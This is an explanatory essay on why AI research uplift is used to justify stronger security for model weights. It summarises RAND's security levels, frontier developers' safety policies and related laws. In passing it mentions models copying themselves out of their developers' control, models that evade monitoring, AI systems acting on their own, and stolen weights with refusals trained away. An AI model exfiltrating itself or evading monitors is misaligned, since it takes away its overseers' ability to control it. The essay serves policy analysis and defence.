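# AI research uplift as a reason to secure model weights

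## Background: model weights, research uplift and security levels

Several of the companies that build the most capable AI models publish safety policies. These policies list abilities that could make a model dangerous, set a capability threshold for each (a level of ability at which stronger protections apply) and describe the protections. Most of the listed abilities could be used to harm people in obvious ways, such as helping with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. Some policies also list the ability to speed up AI research. The protections for this ability include better security for the model's weights, the learned numbers that a thief would copy to obtain the model. An uplift-based security requirement is a rule or recommendation that a developer should guard a model's weights more closely once the model gives a stated amount of help to AI research.

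Faster research injures nobody directly, so the reason to secure model weights is the harm that its results can cause later. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) treats research ability as a "cross-cutting risk factor", meaning that it can make several other harms more likely: misuse, models that act against their makers' intentions, and wider disruption of society.

Theft matters because it would let someone else use the model for AI research. The thief, whether a rival, a state or a group that publishes models, could then narrow the leading developer's lead or reach a dangerous ability sooner, and harm could follow. Any of these steps might not happen, and Google allows for that. It will accept less than the recommended security for a model past its research threshold if it judges the existing protection adequate, for example because other developers protect similar models no better,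 or if it thinks the benefits of releasing the weights outweigh the risks.

### What a copy of the weights gives its holder

A modern AI model consists of a fixed arrangement of calculations, called the architecture, and a very large set of numbers used in them, called the weights. Training adjusts the weights until the calculations turn questions into useful answers. The trained weights are saved in a file, which runs to terabytes for the largest models.

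*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, singles out the weights because they hold the results of the most expensive work in developing a model. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and the developers also needed data and accumulated research know-how. A thief who copies the weights avoids these costs. According to RAND, the thief would then need only the model's architecture, which might be worked out from the structure of the weights, and computing power, which RAND estimated would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). At that price, a billion tokens, enough text for several thousand novels, would cost less than $5,000.

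That list is short because it covers only running the model. Putting thousands of copies to work on research at once requires many specialised chips, software that spreads a terabyte-sized model across them, and engineers to keep the system running. A rival AI company already has all of these, unlike a hobbyist, who has none.

The techniques and design know-how behind a model are also worth stealing. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND follow-up to the 2024 study, compares them with weights. Someone who steals weights can immediately run the model or fine-tune it (train it further on new examples) without doing any research of their own. A stolen technique is useless until the thief has the computing power, data and talent to train a model with it, but it can then improve every later model. Techniques are also much harder to guard,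 since someone may be able to explain one in a short conversation. Security planners started with weights in good part because they are large, sit in known places and rarely need to be read out in full.

A developer cannot recall model weights once someone else has a copy. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem for weights that a developer has published on purpose. Hosting sites can take the file down, which deters casual users, but anyone who has saved it can keep it or post it again, and the developer cannot make them install a fix. The same is true of a stolen copy, whose holder can also fine-tune away the model's trained refusals. After an ordinary breach, a company can make stolen passwords worthless by changing them, but it has no similar remedy for stolen weights. The harm does fade, because newer models will soon surpass even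 a leading one, so much of the debate about theft is about how many months of advantage a copy gives.

### Research uplift and research automation

Research uplift is how much an AI system speeds up AI research that people still direct. For example, an engineer who wants to test a new way of ordering training data might save a few days by having a model write and debug the code, but she still chooses the question and judges the results herself. Twofold uplift means that a laboratory makes as much progress in one month as it would make in two months without AI help. The multiple refers to research as a whole, so a tool that writes code ten times faster than a person gives much less than tenfold uplift if deciding what to try and waiting for experiments to finish take as long as before.

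Research automation means that AI systems choose experiments, run them and build on the results in place of human researchers. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) cites two forecasts. OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028, and Anthropic's chief executive has said that AI may be only one or two years away from autonomously building its next generation.

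How much security one can justify depends partly on whether a model speeds up human researchers or automates their work. Thiergart and colleagues wrote a draft standard for the strongest protection an AI company might need, and they name a laboratory close to fully automated research as a primary use case. They argue that by then a model is worth more to the company for its own research than for serving paying customers, and that states have strong reasons to steal it. A model that makes human researchers somewhat faster is less valuable to a thief, who must still have good researchers to benefit from it. A policy that asks for strong security at the uplift stage therefore starts from a weaker premise. Lead time also supports such a policy, because some protections take years to build and a company that waits for automation before starting on them will get them too late.

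### How a model's ability reaches other people

Most users of a leading model never touch its weights. They have hosted access, which means that they send requests to servers run by the developer or a cloud provider and receive the model's output. The developer can watch what they do, refuse a request or close an account. With open release the developer gives up those controls and posts the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model an open-weight model. (People often say "open source", but as Bengio and colleagues point out, most such developers keep the training code and data to themselves.)

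Weight theft is the unauthorised copying of weights by an outsider or an employee. Weights can also leak by accident, through a careless setting or a partner who passes on a file meant for a few people. RAND counted at least one irreversible leak of a top model by 2024. In distillation, someone trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", and the student picks up part of the teacher's ability. This requires only hosted access to the teacher, so others can copy some of a model's abilities even if its weights are secure.

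How much any of these matters depends on what the recipient could have obtained anyway. Bengio and colleagues use the term "marginal risk" for the risk a model adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. In February 2026 they estimated that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones. A thief who steals a model only slightly better than a free download gains little. But Bengio and colleagues also warn that a series of releases, each with an acceptable marginal risk, can add up to a large increase in total risk.

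### RAND's attackers and security levels

Later work on AI security takes much of its vocabulary from the 2024 study led by Sella Nevo. The team interviewed 32 experts, including eight senior security staff from frontier AI companies and six government specialists in national security, and searched the literature for records of real attacks. It identified 38 attack routes. The team included a route if it found evidence that somebody had used it, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that have never become public.

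The routes fall into nine categories:

- running unauthorised code
- compromising existing credentials
- undermining the access control system
- bypassing that system altogether
- attacks specific to AI, including distillation
- nontrivial access to data or networks
- unauthorised physical access
- supply chain attacks
- human intelligence, which works through people and not machines

The experts scored each route from 1 to 5 for how likely a single operation by each class of attacker was to succeed against an average technology company with basic defences. RAND describes the published scores as a rough centre of opinion, not a true average. The scores shaped the security levels. A defence against a route belongs to the lowest level whose attacker has a realistic chance of using that route. Eight routes looked infeasible for the three weaker classes of attacker but feasible for at least one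 of the two strongest, so a company that plans only for criminals may never have considered them.

Attackers are ranked on a scale of five "operational capacities", OC1 to OC5, each with a corresponding security level, SL1 to SL5. The follow-up by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduces both scales.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Typical resources for one operation | Strength of the promise |
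|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Likely thwarts attempts |
| SL2 | OC2: professionals looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Likely thwarts most |
| SL3 | OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with far less money but real access | Likely thwarts attempts |
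| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people with varied skills, a year, up to $10 million, state resources | Likely thwarts most |
| SL5 | OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion, state infrastructure built over decades | "Could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most |

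The same state can appear in both of the last two rows. RAND estimates that the top cyber-capable nations can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful of OC5 operations. The difference between SL4 and SL5 is therefore how badly the state wants this particular model. A model that speeds up research may do more damage once stolen, and states may also give stealing it a higher priority.

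Insiders are in the middle of the scale because stopping them costs about as much as stopping a crime syndicate, even though the measures differ. SL2 does not cover insiders, and RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

Each level adds to the ones below it. At SL2 the weights are stored only on servers, never on laptops. SL3 reduces the number of people with access and requires those who still have it to work through an interface that resists copying. SL4 adds confidential computing, which keeps the weights encrypted even from most of the machine that runs them, and hardware limits on how fast data can leave. These limits work because the file is so big. Copying two terabytes through a link capped at one megabyte per second would take about 23 days. SL5 puts stored weights on a completely isolated network. The number of independent layers of defence rises from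 two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

RAND's experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed widely on SL4 and SL5. Their views on the higher levels ranged from the claim that SL3 measures would already stop everyone to the claim that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They also disagreed about whether output limits work at all, and whether a company must restrict access to a few dozen people or fewer. The analysis mostly assumes that a foreign state is stealing the weights in secret, so a company whose own government wants them has a harder problem than the table suggests. The levels are well described, but they don't specify how much security any model needs, so a policy that adopts SL3 or SL4 has to justify that choice on other grounds.

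### Whether anyone can reach SL5

In 2024 RAND wrote, "Achieving SL5 is currently not possible." Off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. Some of the necessary equipment did not exist yet, and companies would probably need help from the national security community. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* has since proposed a national effort to reach SL5.

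The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, published a draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues in March 2026. It aims to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029, so that a laboratory could then implement it within six months of deciding to. The draft covers training and research as well as finished models. It leaves open whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help, and whether anyone can secure long-distance links between data centres against a state. Current AI chips also fall short of the requirements, and their makers' commercial security models exclude physical attack. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders and experts in July what the field most needed. Confidential computing and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights both ranked in the top ten by importance.

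RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), published a month later, reaches a more hopeful conclusion. It sets out a design for purpose-built SL5 facilities that run trained models, and argues that builders could construct one today with proven technology. The trade-offs are limited connectivity, fixed software and tightly restricted physical access, and RAND recommends such centres for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. It also urges the field to begin detailed design and prototyping, so its claim of feasibility is an engineering judgement rather than a report on a working site.

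Even if the judgement is right, it applies only partly to research uplift. A model speeds up a laboratory's research when many people query it, alter it and run experiments around it, and a sealed facility with fixed software prevents much of that. The relevant date for a working research laboratory is still the Task Force's 2028 or 2029.

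## How safety policies tie security to research uplift

The leading companies' policies stop short of SL5. Google recommends SL4 for a model that can do the work of Google's researchers and SL3 for one that has sped that work up. Anthropic recommends something close to SL4 to the industry as a whole, and OpenAI doesn't use RAND's scale. The companies also differ over how much research uplift should trigger better security, why it should, and how firmly they commit to providing it.

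### Google's threshold, from "could" to "has been used"

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published the first version of its framework in May 2024. The lower of the framework's two research thresholds applied to a model that "could significantly accelerate AI research at a cutting-edge lab if deployed widely" (Google DeepMind, 2024). Its example was a tripling of the pace of algorithmic progress, which is progress from better training methods and model designs rather than more chips. A model would also qualify if it could speed up other AI research groups by a comparable amount.

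That last clause and the reason given for it both fit the worry about theft, since the most likely thief is another AI research group. The reason is that a mismanaged model of this kind could help malicious actors develop cutting-edge systems, which would make harm from misuse more likely if AI models by then had the dangerous abilities covered by the other thresholds. Even in 2024, then, the argument depended on both the thief's research going faster and something harmful being within the thief's reach.

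The 2024 version had a scale of security measures, from ordinary corporate controls to restricting weights so that almost no human can access them, but it didn't assign a level to any threshold. In February 2025, version 2.0 (Google DeepMind, 2025) assigned SL3 to acceleration, SL4 to full automation, and SL2 to every other misuse threshold. The new trigger for SL3 was a model that "can or has been used to accelerate AI development", making AI progress substantially faster than in 2020–2024, for example twice as fast.

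The change from threefold to twofold does not necessarily lower the bar, because the first number refers to the pace of algorithmic progress alone and the second to the pace of AI progress overall. If better algorithms and more computing power each account for half of AI progress, tripling the pace of algorithmic progress alone gives 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2, a doubling overall. On that assumption, the two versions describe much the same model.

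In version 3.0, from September 2025, Google dropped the words "can or", the twofold example and the reference years. The trigger is now a model that "has been used to accelerate AI development", with progress substantially faster than "historical rates". Version 3.1, from April 2026, keeps this wording and was still the newest edition in late September, according to Rijo (2026), *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*.

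A model can meet one wording and not the other. Under "can", testers could decide that a new model would double the pace of research before anyone at Google had used it for that. Under "has been used", the speed-up must already have happened. A newly trained model has no record of use, so on a literal reading it falls below the threshold in its first weeks, when a copy would be worth most to a thief. In practice, a laboratory whose previous model had crossed the threshold would presumably guard the next one too. The lack of a number or reference years also makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether Google has reached the threshold, and the sentence doesn't specify whether "AI progress" means Google's own or everyone's.

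Google has a reasonable argument for relying on its own experience to judge research uplift. It doesn't expect any other group to put significantly more effort into AI research than it does, so its own speed-up is decent evidence of what the model could do for someone else. Its tests for help with weapons, by contrast, must allow for attackers who work harder than its testers did to draw out a model's abilities. Google also sets an "alert threshold" slightly below each main one. A model that reaches it gets a closer assessment and a response plan, which should give Google some extra time. How much time depends on how fast models are improving, and some SL4 protections take years to build.

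The automation threshold still depends on what a model can do, but each revision of its cost test has made it easier to reach. In 2024, a model had to be able to run the whole research pipeline for a fraction of the cost of human labour. In version 2.0, the cost only had to be competitive with that of people using AI tools. Since version 3.0, a model qualifies if it can fully automate the work of "any team of researchers at Google" trying to improve AI capabilities, at roughly comparable total cost.

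### Why Google asks for more here than for weapons

Google gives a reason for each security level it recommends. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the people a model would help most have low to medium resources, and Google thinks they are unlikely to be capable of a theft at RAND's OC3 level. For cyberattacks, well-resourced states might well want the model, but defenders can automate too and society can adapt after a theft. Harmful manipulation works slowly enough for social defences to matter.

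Neither reassurance applies to research uplift. A thief who can use the model is almost by definition a capable organisation. Adaptation is also less reassuring, because Google is concerned that the theft itself would damage society's ability to adapt to powerful AI and govern it, perhaps for a long time. Someone with unrestricted access could more quickly develop stronger models and the other dangerous abilities on Google's list. Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) gives the same reason for setting "particularly high" security levels in this area.

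Google has also argued against going higher than SL3 for acceleration. Since version 3.0 it has said it expects the speed-up to come from "systems of models integrated with workflows" and not from the model alone. A thief with only the weights would therefore get less than the full benefit, which counts against security that would substantially slow Google's own work. This is an empirical claim, and Google offers no measurement to support it. A rival that already has comparable software and working habits would get most of the benefit from the weights alone.

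Google recommends "exceptional security" for models that can automate AI research, even if this substantially slows innovation. Anyone with such a model and enough computing power, or an AI system acting for itself, could quickly reach abilities far beyond those at Google's other thresholds. That could be catastrophic if nobody has an effective defence.

The gap between the security required for research uplift and for other risks has narrowed since 2025. Version 3.1 raised the weapons, cyber and manipulation thresholds from SL2 to a new "Security Level 2+", which adds measures against insiders and well-resourced attackers other than states. RAND designed SL3 for largely the same attackers. The SL2+ measures include dedicated insider-risk staff, background checks, exercises that imitate skilled attackers and a round-the-clock response team. For SL3, Google adds measures to stop one person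 from reaching the weights alone, hardened infrastructure and controls on data leaving the network. SL4 would also isolate the weights, strengthen data-centre security and reduce the number of ways in.

Google adopts only the goal behind each RAND security level, so "SL3" in its framework indicates which attackers Google aims to stop but doesn't commit the company to RAND's measures. Google notes that RAND didn't design the scale for dangers from AI research ability, but the company uses the scale because it knows of no better reference.

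### From outside thieves to Google's own models

Google's response has always included more than security. Version 2.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework treated research ability as a misuse risk. Google DeepMind promised that a model that had reached a misuse threshold would go on general release only after an internal body had approved a safety case, a written argument that the risk is acceptably low. Version 3.0 extended this review to large-scale internal use. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) explained in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that models with this much research ability might act in ways nobody had directed, and that the company was likely to build them into its own AI development. Version 3.1 applies the review to "high-risk" internal uses, which include automating AI research. The possible safeguards are limits on what the model can access, monitoring, audits and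 further training.

Version 3.0 of the framework also took research ability out of the misuse chapter, and version 3.1 merged it with misalignment, the risk that a model acts against its makers' intentions. In the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), Google places it under loss of control and reports no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. Theft is still the reason for the security levels, but Google now also values secure weights because they make it harder for a model to copy itself out.

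Google describes SL3 and SL4 as recommendations to the whole field, and it may judge lesser security adequate for its own models on the grounds already described. In 2024, Google DeepMind said that if a model reached the warning level before protections were ready, it would put deployment or development on hold or bring in additional protocols, such as more precise tests. Version 2.0 softened this to a response plan that "may involve" a hold. Under version 3.1, adequate security is one condition for accepting the risk of further development, and Google decides what is adequate. An outside commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, rates the revision an improvement overall but criticises Google's continued reliance on internal judgement with little external accountability. That criticism seems fair for the research thresholds in particular, where much of the evidence is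 Google's own record of how quickly its research is progressing.

### OpenAI's two levels of self-improvement

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers the same ability under the name "AI self-improvement". A model reaches the High level when its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with what they had in 2024. OpenAI's threshold is based on how much help researchers receive, while Google's is based on how much faster AI progresses. An extra engineer for everyone would probably not double the pace of research if researchers still had to wait for chips to run experiments, so a model could reach OpenAI's High level and remain well below the twofold mark that Google once used.

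The Critical level is fully automated AI research, and OpenAI gives two ways of recognising it. The early sign is a research agent that outperforms human scientists. The other sign is visible only afterwards: OpenAI achieves a generation of improvement, such as the step from its o1 model to o3, in about four weeks, a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months.

OpenAI lists only security controls as a safeguard for models that are High in self-improvement. A model that is High in biology or cybersecurity also needs safeguards against misuse before outsiders can use it, and a model that is High in cybersecurity needs safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use. Elsewhere in the framework, however, OpenAI lists a report on misalignment safeguards as a potential response for models that can carry out long sequences of actions without human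 direction and are High or Critical in a tracked category, such as self-improvement. A capable research agent could easily meet both conditions.

OpenAI wants security at the High level mainly because security takes time to build. Reaching High suggests that self-improvement may be starting to accelerate. By the time a model is Critical, OpenAI will need large investments in safety research, operations and security, so it must have made significant progress on them by High. This reasoning would hold even if no rival wanted the model. At the Critical level, OpenAI worries that new abilities and risks would appear faster than its oversight could identify them, to the point of endangering human control of the system.

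Google and OpenAI both ask for better security once a model speeds up research, but only Google's stated reason depends on what a thief would do with a stolen copy. OpenAI's policy is therefore weak evidence for the theft argument, and its reason for better security would still hold if thieves were shown to gain little.

OpenAI must model the threats to its systems, defend those systems in layers, give each employee only the access a job requires, vet its suppliers, monitor its logs around the clock and submit to outside audits. It cites several general security standards, including ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. But it doesn't state which attackers these controls together should defeat, so nobody can place them on RAND's scale from the text alone. Many of the controls are good practice for any large technology company, and RAND judged such practice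 insufficient against a determined state.

OpenAI makes the controls a requirement for itself, which is stronger than Google's recommendation, but it also judges its own compliance. A Safety Advisory Group assesses the safeguards and makes a recommendation, but company leaders decide and can do so without the group. A board committee can review their decision, and the full board can reverse it. OpenAI may also lower its safeguards, under stated conditions, if another developer releases a comparable model with weaker ones.

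For a Critical model, OpenAI would halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) reported early evidence that its coming model Astra might be Critical in another category, cybersecurity. The company had paused one kind of training for two weeks on the models it meant to release, and was holding back its largest planned run while smaller ones went ahead. In September it confirmed the rating in *Path to Astra*, with stronger safeguards for release. A model that automated research would fall under the same requirement to halt, so Astra is the nearest precedent. In that case OpenAI slowed and partly paused development while it strengthened its protections. The security work it described was mainly meant to limit what a model can reach from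 inside the research clusters, though isolated networks also help against theft.

### What OpenAI's 2026 documents change

OpenAI published a second framework in May 2026 to explain how it meets new laws in California and the European Union. When announcing it, OpenAI (2026) said the older Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks, and that framework's self-improvement thresholds remain in force. In August the company promised to "evolve" the Preparedness Framework, but it was still applying it to Astra on 1 September.

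OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has no separate category for research ability. It covers cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and mentions self-improvement as one way people could lose control of a model. OpenAI sorts models into three tiers of loss-of-control risk by how complex a task they can complete and how well they can evade monitoring, not by how much they speed up research. At the middle tier, a model roughly matches an expert on long and complex work and can reliably escape detection.

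The document also describes how OpenAI protects unreleased weights: encryption, approval by more than one person, detailed logs, limits on the rate of access, staff screening and restricted outbound connections. These protections apply to its frontier models in general. The document does not call for strengthening them when a model gets better at AI research, so only the 2025 framework links security to uplift.

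### Anthropic's move from requirement to recommendation

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* used to contain the firmest rule of the three. Version 2.2, from May 2025, had two research thresholds, each tied to a security standard from Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASL). A model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher required the ASL-3 standard. That standard aims to stop criminal groups, corporate spies and most insiders, but in version 2.2 it didn't cover sophisticated insiders or those whom a state had recruited or compromised. Anthropic also had to make a written case that it had identified and reduced the most immediate risks from a model with goals of its own.

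The higher threshold was a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, defined as two years of average 2018–2024 progress in a single year. Anthropic measured progress in effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in algorithms. It put the average at about 35-fold a year, so a model would cross the threshold if it brought about roughly 1,000-fold growth (35 × 35) in one year. For such a model, Anthropic required at least the ASL-4 standard, meant to withstand theft by states, and expected that more might be necessary. Its reason, closer to OpenAI's than to Google's, was that development could outrun the company's ability to deal with emerging risks.

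Google and Anthropic put their thresholds for AI research in opposite orders. Google's lower threshold is faster progress and its upper one is the replacement of researchers, while Anthropic's lower threshold was the replacement of junior researchers and its upper one was faster progress. In early 2025 both companies defined faster progress as a doubling of the pace, measured against slightly different reference years, but they attached different protection to it. Google recommended SL3, which is designed to stop criminals and insiders, and Anthropic required protection against states. The size of the speed-up evidently doesn't settle how much security it justifies. That also depends on who would try to steal the weights and how much the weights would help them, which the two companies seem to have judged differently.

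The current policy, version 3.4 of July 2026, separates what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do from what it plans to do alone. It now recommends protection near RAND's SL4 for the whole industry, while Anthropic's own plan is to research better security. That plan gives outsiders no standard for checking the security of a particular model, though the research may well lead to stronger protection. After this change, none of the three companies unconditionally promises SL4 protection for a model that automates AI research.

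### Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI testing organisation METR, compares twelve company policies and lists capability thresholds and weight security among their common elements. Fewer policies tie weight security to a capability threshold for research ability.

Under Amazon's 2025 framework, a model reaches the threshold for automated AI research when it can replace human researchers and develop frontier models from start to finish. Amazon is concerned that such a model could speed up work on weapons and cyberattacks. The framework sets no lower threshold for a model that only makes researchers faster. Microsoft includes AI research in a wider category, "advanced autonomy", for models that complete expert-level tasks by themselves. A model that Microsoft rates as high-risk in any category should be secured against cybercrime groups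 and insiders.

Meta's 2025 framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, but set no threshold for AI research capabilities. xAI's 2025 framework covered malicious use and loss of control. It set a general aim of preventing motivated non-state actors from stealing critical model information, regardless of how much the model could contribute to AI research.

### What the law requires for weights

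The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. Companies can sign the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply. Signatories must state which attackers their security is meant to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders, taking into account what their models can do now and are expected to do, and then choose measures to match. A model is exempt if it is less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download, so the rule takes marginal risk into account.

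Research uplift doesn't trigger a particular level of protection under the Code. It can still affect security indirectly, because the Code treats self-improvement as a source of loss of control, and a more capable model should lead a signatory to plan for stronger attackers. Two companies could both comply while planning for quite different attackers.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised changes or transfers by insiders and outsiders. The law sets no minimum level of security. It covers catastrophic risks, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage, through listed routes that include weapons, cyberattacks and models that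 evade control, but not faster AI research.

New York's RAISE Act, as amended, follows much the same model. Large developers must publish how they manage severe risks, including their security practices, and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. It too has no threshold for research uplift. The governor signed the Act in December 2025, and it is due to take effect in January 2027.

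California's SB 53 requires a developer to follow the framework it publishes, so a voluntary promise can become a legal duty if the company includes it in that framework. OpenAI names the *Frontier Governance Framework* as its SB 53 framework and says the older *Preparedness Framework* covers practices that can go beyond the law. Its only rule linking security to research uplift is in the *Preparedness Framework*, so OpenAI could probably drop or fail to follow that rule without breaching SB 53. It would still have to follow the general weight protections in the *Frontier Governance Framework*.

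### The policies side by side

| Policy | Research trigger | Security for the weights | Main reason given | How binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google 3.1, acceleration | Model "has been used" to speed up AI progress substantially | SL3 | A thief could reach stronger models and other dangerous abilities sooner | Recommendation; Google may judge less to be adequate |
| Google 3.1, automation | Model can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | SL4 | A thief with enough computing power could far surpass the other thresholds quickly | Recommendation to the whole field, with the same discretion |
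| OpenAI 2025, High | Like a good mid-career engineer for every researcher, against a 2024 baseline | Listed controls, with no RAND level | Security must be well advanced before research is automated | Company requirement; leaders decide |
| OpenAI 2025, Critical | Fully automated research, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the 2024 time | Not yet specified | Risks could appear faster than oversight can catch them | Development halts until standards exist |
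| Anthropic 2.2, lower threshold | Full automation of an entry-level remote researcher | ASL-3, against criminals and most insiders | Development could outrun the handling of new risks | Company requirement, since replaced |
| Anthropic 2.2, higher threshold | Two years of average progress in one | At least ASL-4, against states | As above | Company requirement, since replaced |
| Anthropic 3.4 | Advanced AI research ability | Near SL4 | Strong protection has to be an industry-wide effort | Recommendation to the industry; the company's own plan is security research |
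| Amazon 2025 | Full automation of AI development | Listed measures, with no RAND level | Faster work on weapons and cyberattacks | Company commitment |
| Microsoft 2025 | Expert-level autonomous work, including AI research | Against cybercrime groups and insiders at high risk | Risks from advanced autonomy | Company commitment |
| Meta and xAI 2025 | None | No research-based level | None for research uplift | Does not apply |
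| EU Code of Practice | None; capability informs the choice of attackers | Matched to the attackers that the signatory names | Unauthorised access, release or theft could create systemic risk | Voluntary to sign; the underlying duty is law |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | None | Practices that the developer publishes | Catastrophic or critical harm | Law, with no minimum level |

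## Why the answer is security and not limits on use

When a model could help someone build a weapon, developers secure its weights against theft and limit what customers can get from it. They limit use by training the model to refuse some requests and by running classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check requests and block dangerous ones. When a model speeds up AI research, developers mostly just secure the weights, as OpenAI does at its High level for self-improvement.

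The policies focus mainly on preventing theft, though some developers also limit use. Google's safeguards for models with strong research ability mostly address misalignment, but they include measures against "large-scale misuse" by people. Since June 2026, Anthropic has filtered some requests for help with AI development.

### Why filters work better against weapons

Most help with AI research is legitimate, and the wording of a request usually doesn't show who is asking or whether the answer will contribute to harm. A student, a hospital training a model to read scans, and a laboratory racing to overtake the leader might all ask why a training run keeps crashing. Biology has ambiguous requests too, since vaccine researchers and weapon makers may study the same viruses, but some biology questions are dangerous almost regardless of who asks them.

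Harm from AI research uplift also builds up differently from harm in biology. OpenAI's High threshold in biology concerns models that could help novices, people with only basic technical training, make a known biological or chemical weapon. If the model refuses to explain one crucial step, a novice may be unable to continue. An AI company's researchers could do most tasks themselves, only more slowly, so a refusal might delay them by a few hours. The danger comes from many thousands of useful answers that together bring a more capable model months sooner, and hardly any of those answers would be worth blocking on its own. A developer could look for a pattern across a whole account, but it would often learn only that the customer does a lot of AI research, as many harmless customers do.

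Hosted access also lets the developer correct mistakes. Because the developer controls the price, the monitoring and the account, it can allow a doubtful request and react later. It cannot correct mistakes this way once the weights are stolen, so preventing theft is more urgent.

Theft of model weights can't be undone, whether the model helps with research or with weapons. This explains why research uplift is a reason for security, but not why security should be almost the only response. The case against adding filters depends on the claim that they would block too much useful work and prevent too little harm.

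### What customers, thieves and downloaders get

| | Hosted access | Stolen weights | Open release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity of use | Limited by price, rate limits and the developer's capacity | Limited by the thief's own chips | Limited by each user's own chips |
| Ability to retrain | None, or only what the developer offers | Full | Full |
| Removal of safeguards | Users can try to trick the filters | The developer's filters are absent, and the holder can train away refusals | Same as for stolen weights |
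| Visibility to the developer | Requests and answers, for as long as it keeps records | None, and the theft itself may go unnoticed | The release is public, but private use is not visible |
| Reversibility | The developer can close the account, but the customer keeps earlier answers | None | None |

Open release differs from theft mainly in that everyone, including people who build defences, knows about the release and can use the model, whereas a thief can keep both the model and the theft secret.

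Anthropic's most capable models show why filters on a hosted service don't protect against theft. The company offers the same model as Claude Fable, which has strict filters and is open to the public, and as Claude Mythos, which has looser filters and is for vetted users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1 confirms that the two have identical weights, so anyone who stole the weights behind Fable would also have Mythos.

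Anthropic estimated in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that a sophisticated, well-resourced state making a determined attempt could have "a significant chance" of reaching the model's unfiltered biological abilities, for instance by stealing the weights. It didn't think such states were prioritising the attempt. A state that stole the weights for their biological abilities would also get all of the model's AI research abilities.

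### How much a rival can simply buy

If research help is legitimate and developers sell it to almost anyone, a rival laboratory can buy it too, and security against theft would not prevent that.

A rival could afford to use a model like Fable 5 heavily. At its launch in June 2026, Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, according to *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, an essay in the AI research newsletter Interconnects. Suppose a rival has 500 researchers who each use 20 million input tokens and 2 million output tokens per working day. That would cost $300 per researcher per day, or about $37.5 million over a year of 250 working days. OpenAI reportedly spent twice as much just on training GPT-4.

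Stealing the weights would save some of that money. RAND's 2024 estimate was less than half a cent per thousand tokens. If that holds for a model like Fable, running a stolen copy would cost under $110 per researcher per day, and the rival would save at least $24 million a year. That is more than the $10 million RAND allows for a standard state operation but far less than the $1 billion it allows for a top-priority one, so cheaper tokens are a weak reason for a major theft. A thief gains more from unrestricted retraining, freedom from filters, secrecy, and a supply that nobody can cut off, none of which a customer can buy.

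Theft therefore adds only the uplift that a rival could not already buy or download. If most of the uplift is for sale, theft adds fairly little, which weakens the case for very expensive security. If a developer limits hosted access so that its rivals can no longer buy the uplift, theft adds more, and they have more reason to steal the weights.

### Terms of use, regional bans and filters

Terms of use are the simplest restriction. Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using Claude to develop competing models and, according to Interconnects, also bar Chinese laboratories from the service. A regional ban completely removes the uplift from that model for companies that obey it, but a company willing to cheat can try to buy access through an intermediary in a permitted country. A request to fix a training script looks the same wherever it comes from. If only honest rivals follow the rule,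 it could even give dishonest ones an advantage over them.

Anthropic gave this as a reason for going further with Fable 5. It wanted to avoid "accelerating the actors most willing to violate these terms". More broadly, it worried about helping other companies build systems as risky as its own without comparable safeguards, though it said it was uncertain how severe that risk was. It added a classifier for a short list of tasks, such as building the software for a model's main training run, spreading training across many machines, and designing AI chips.

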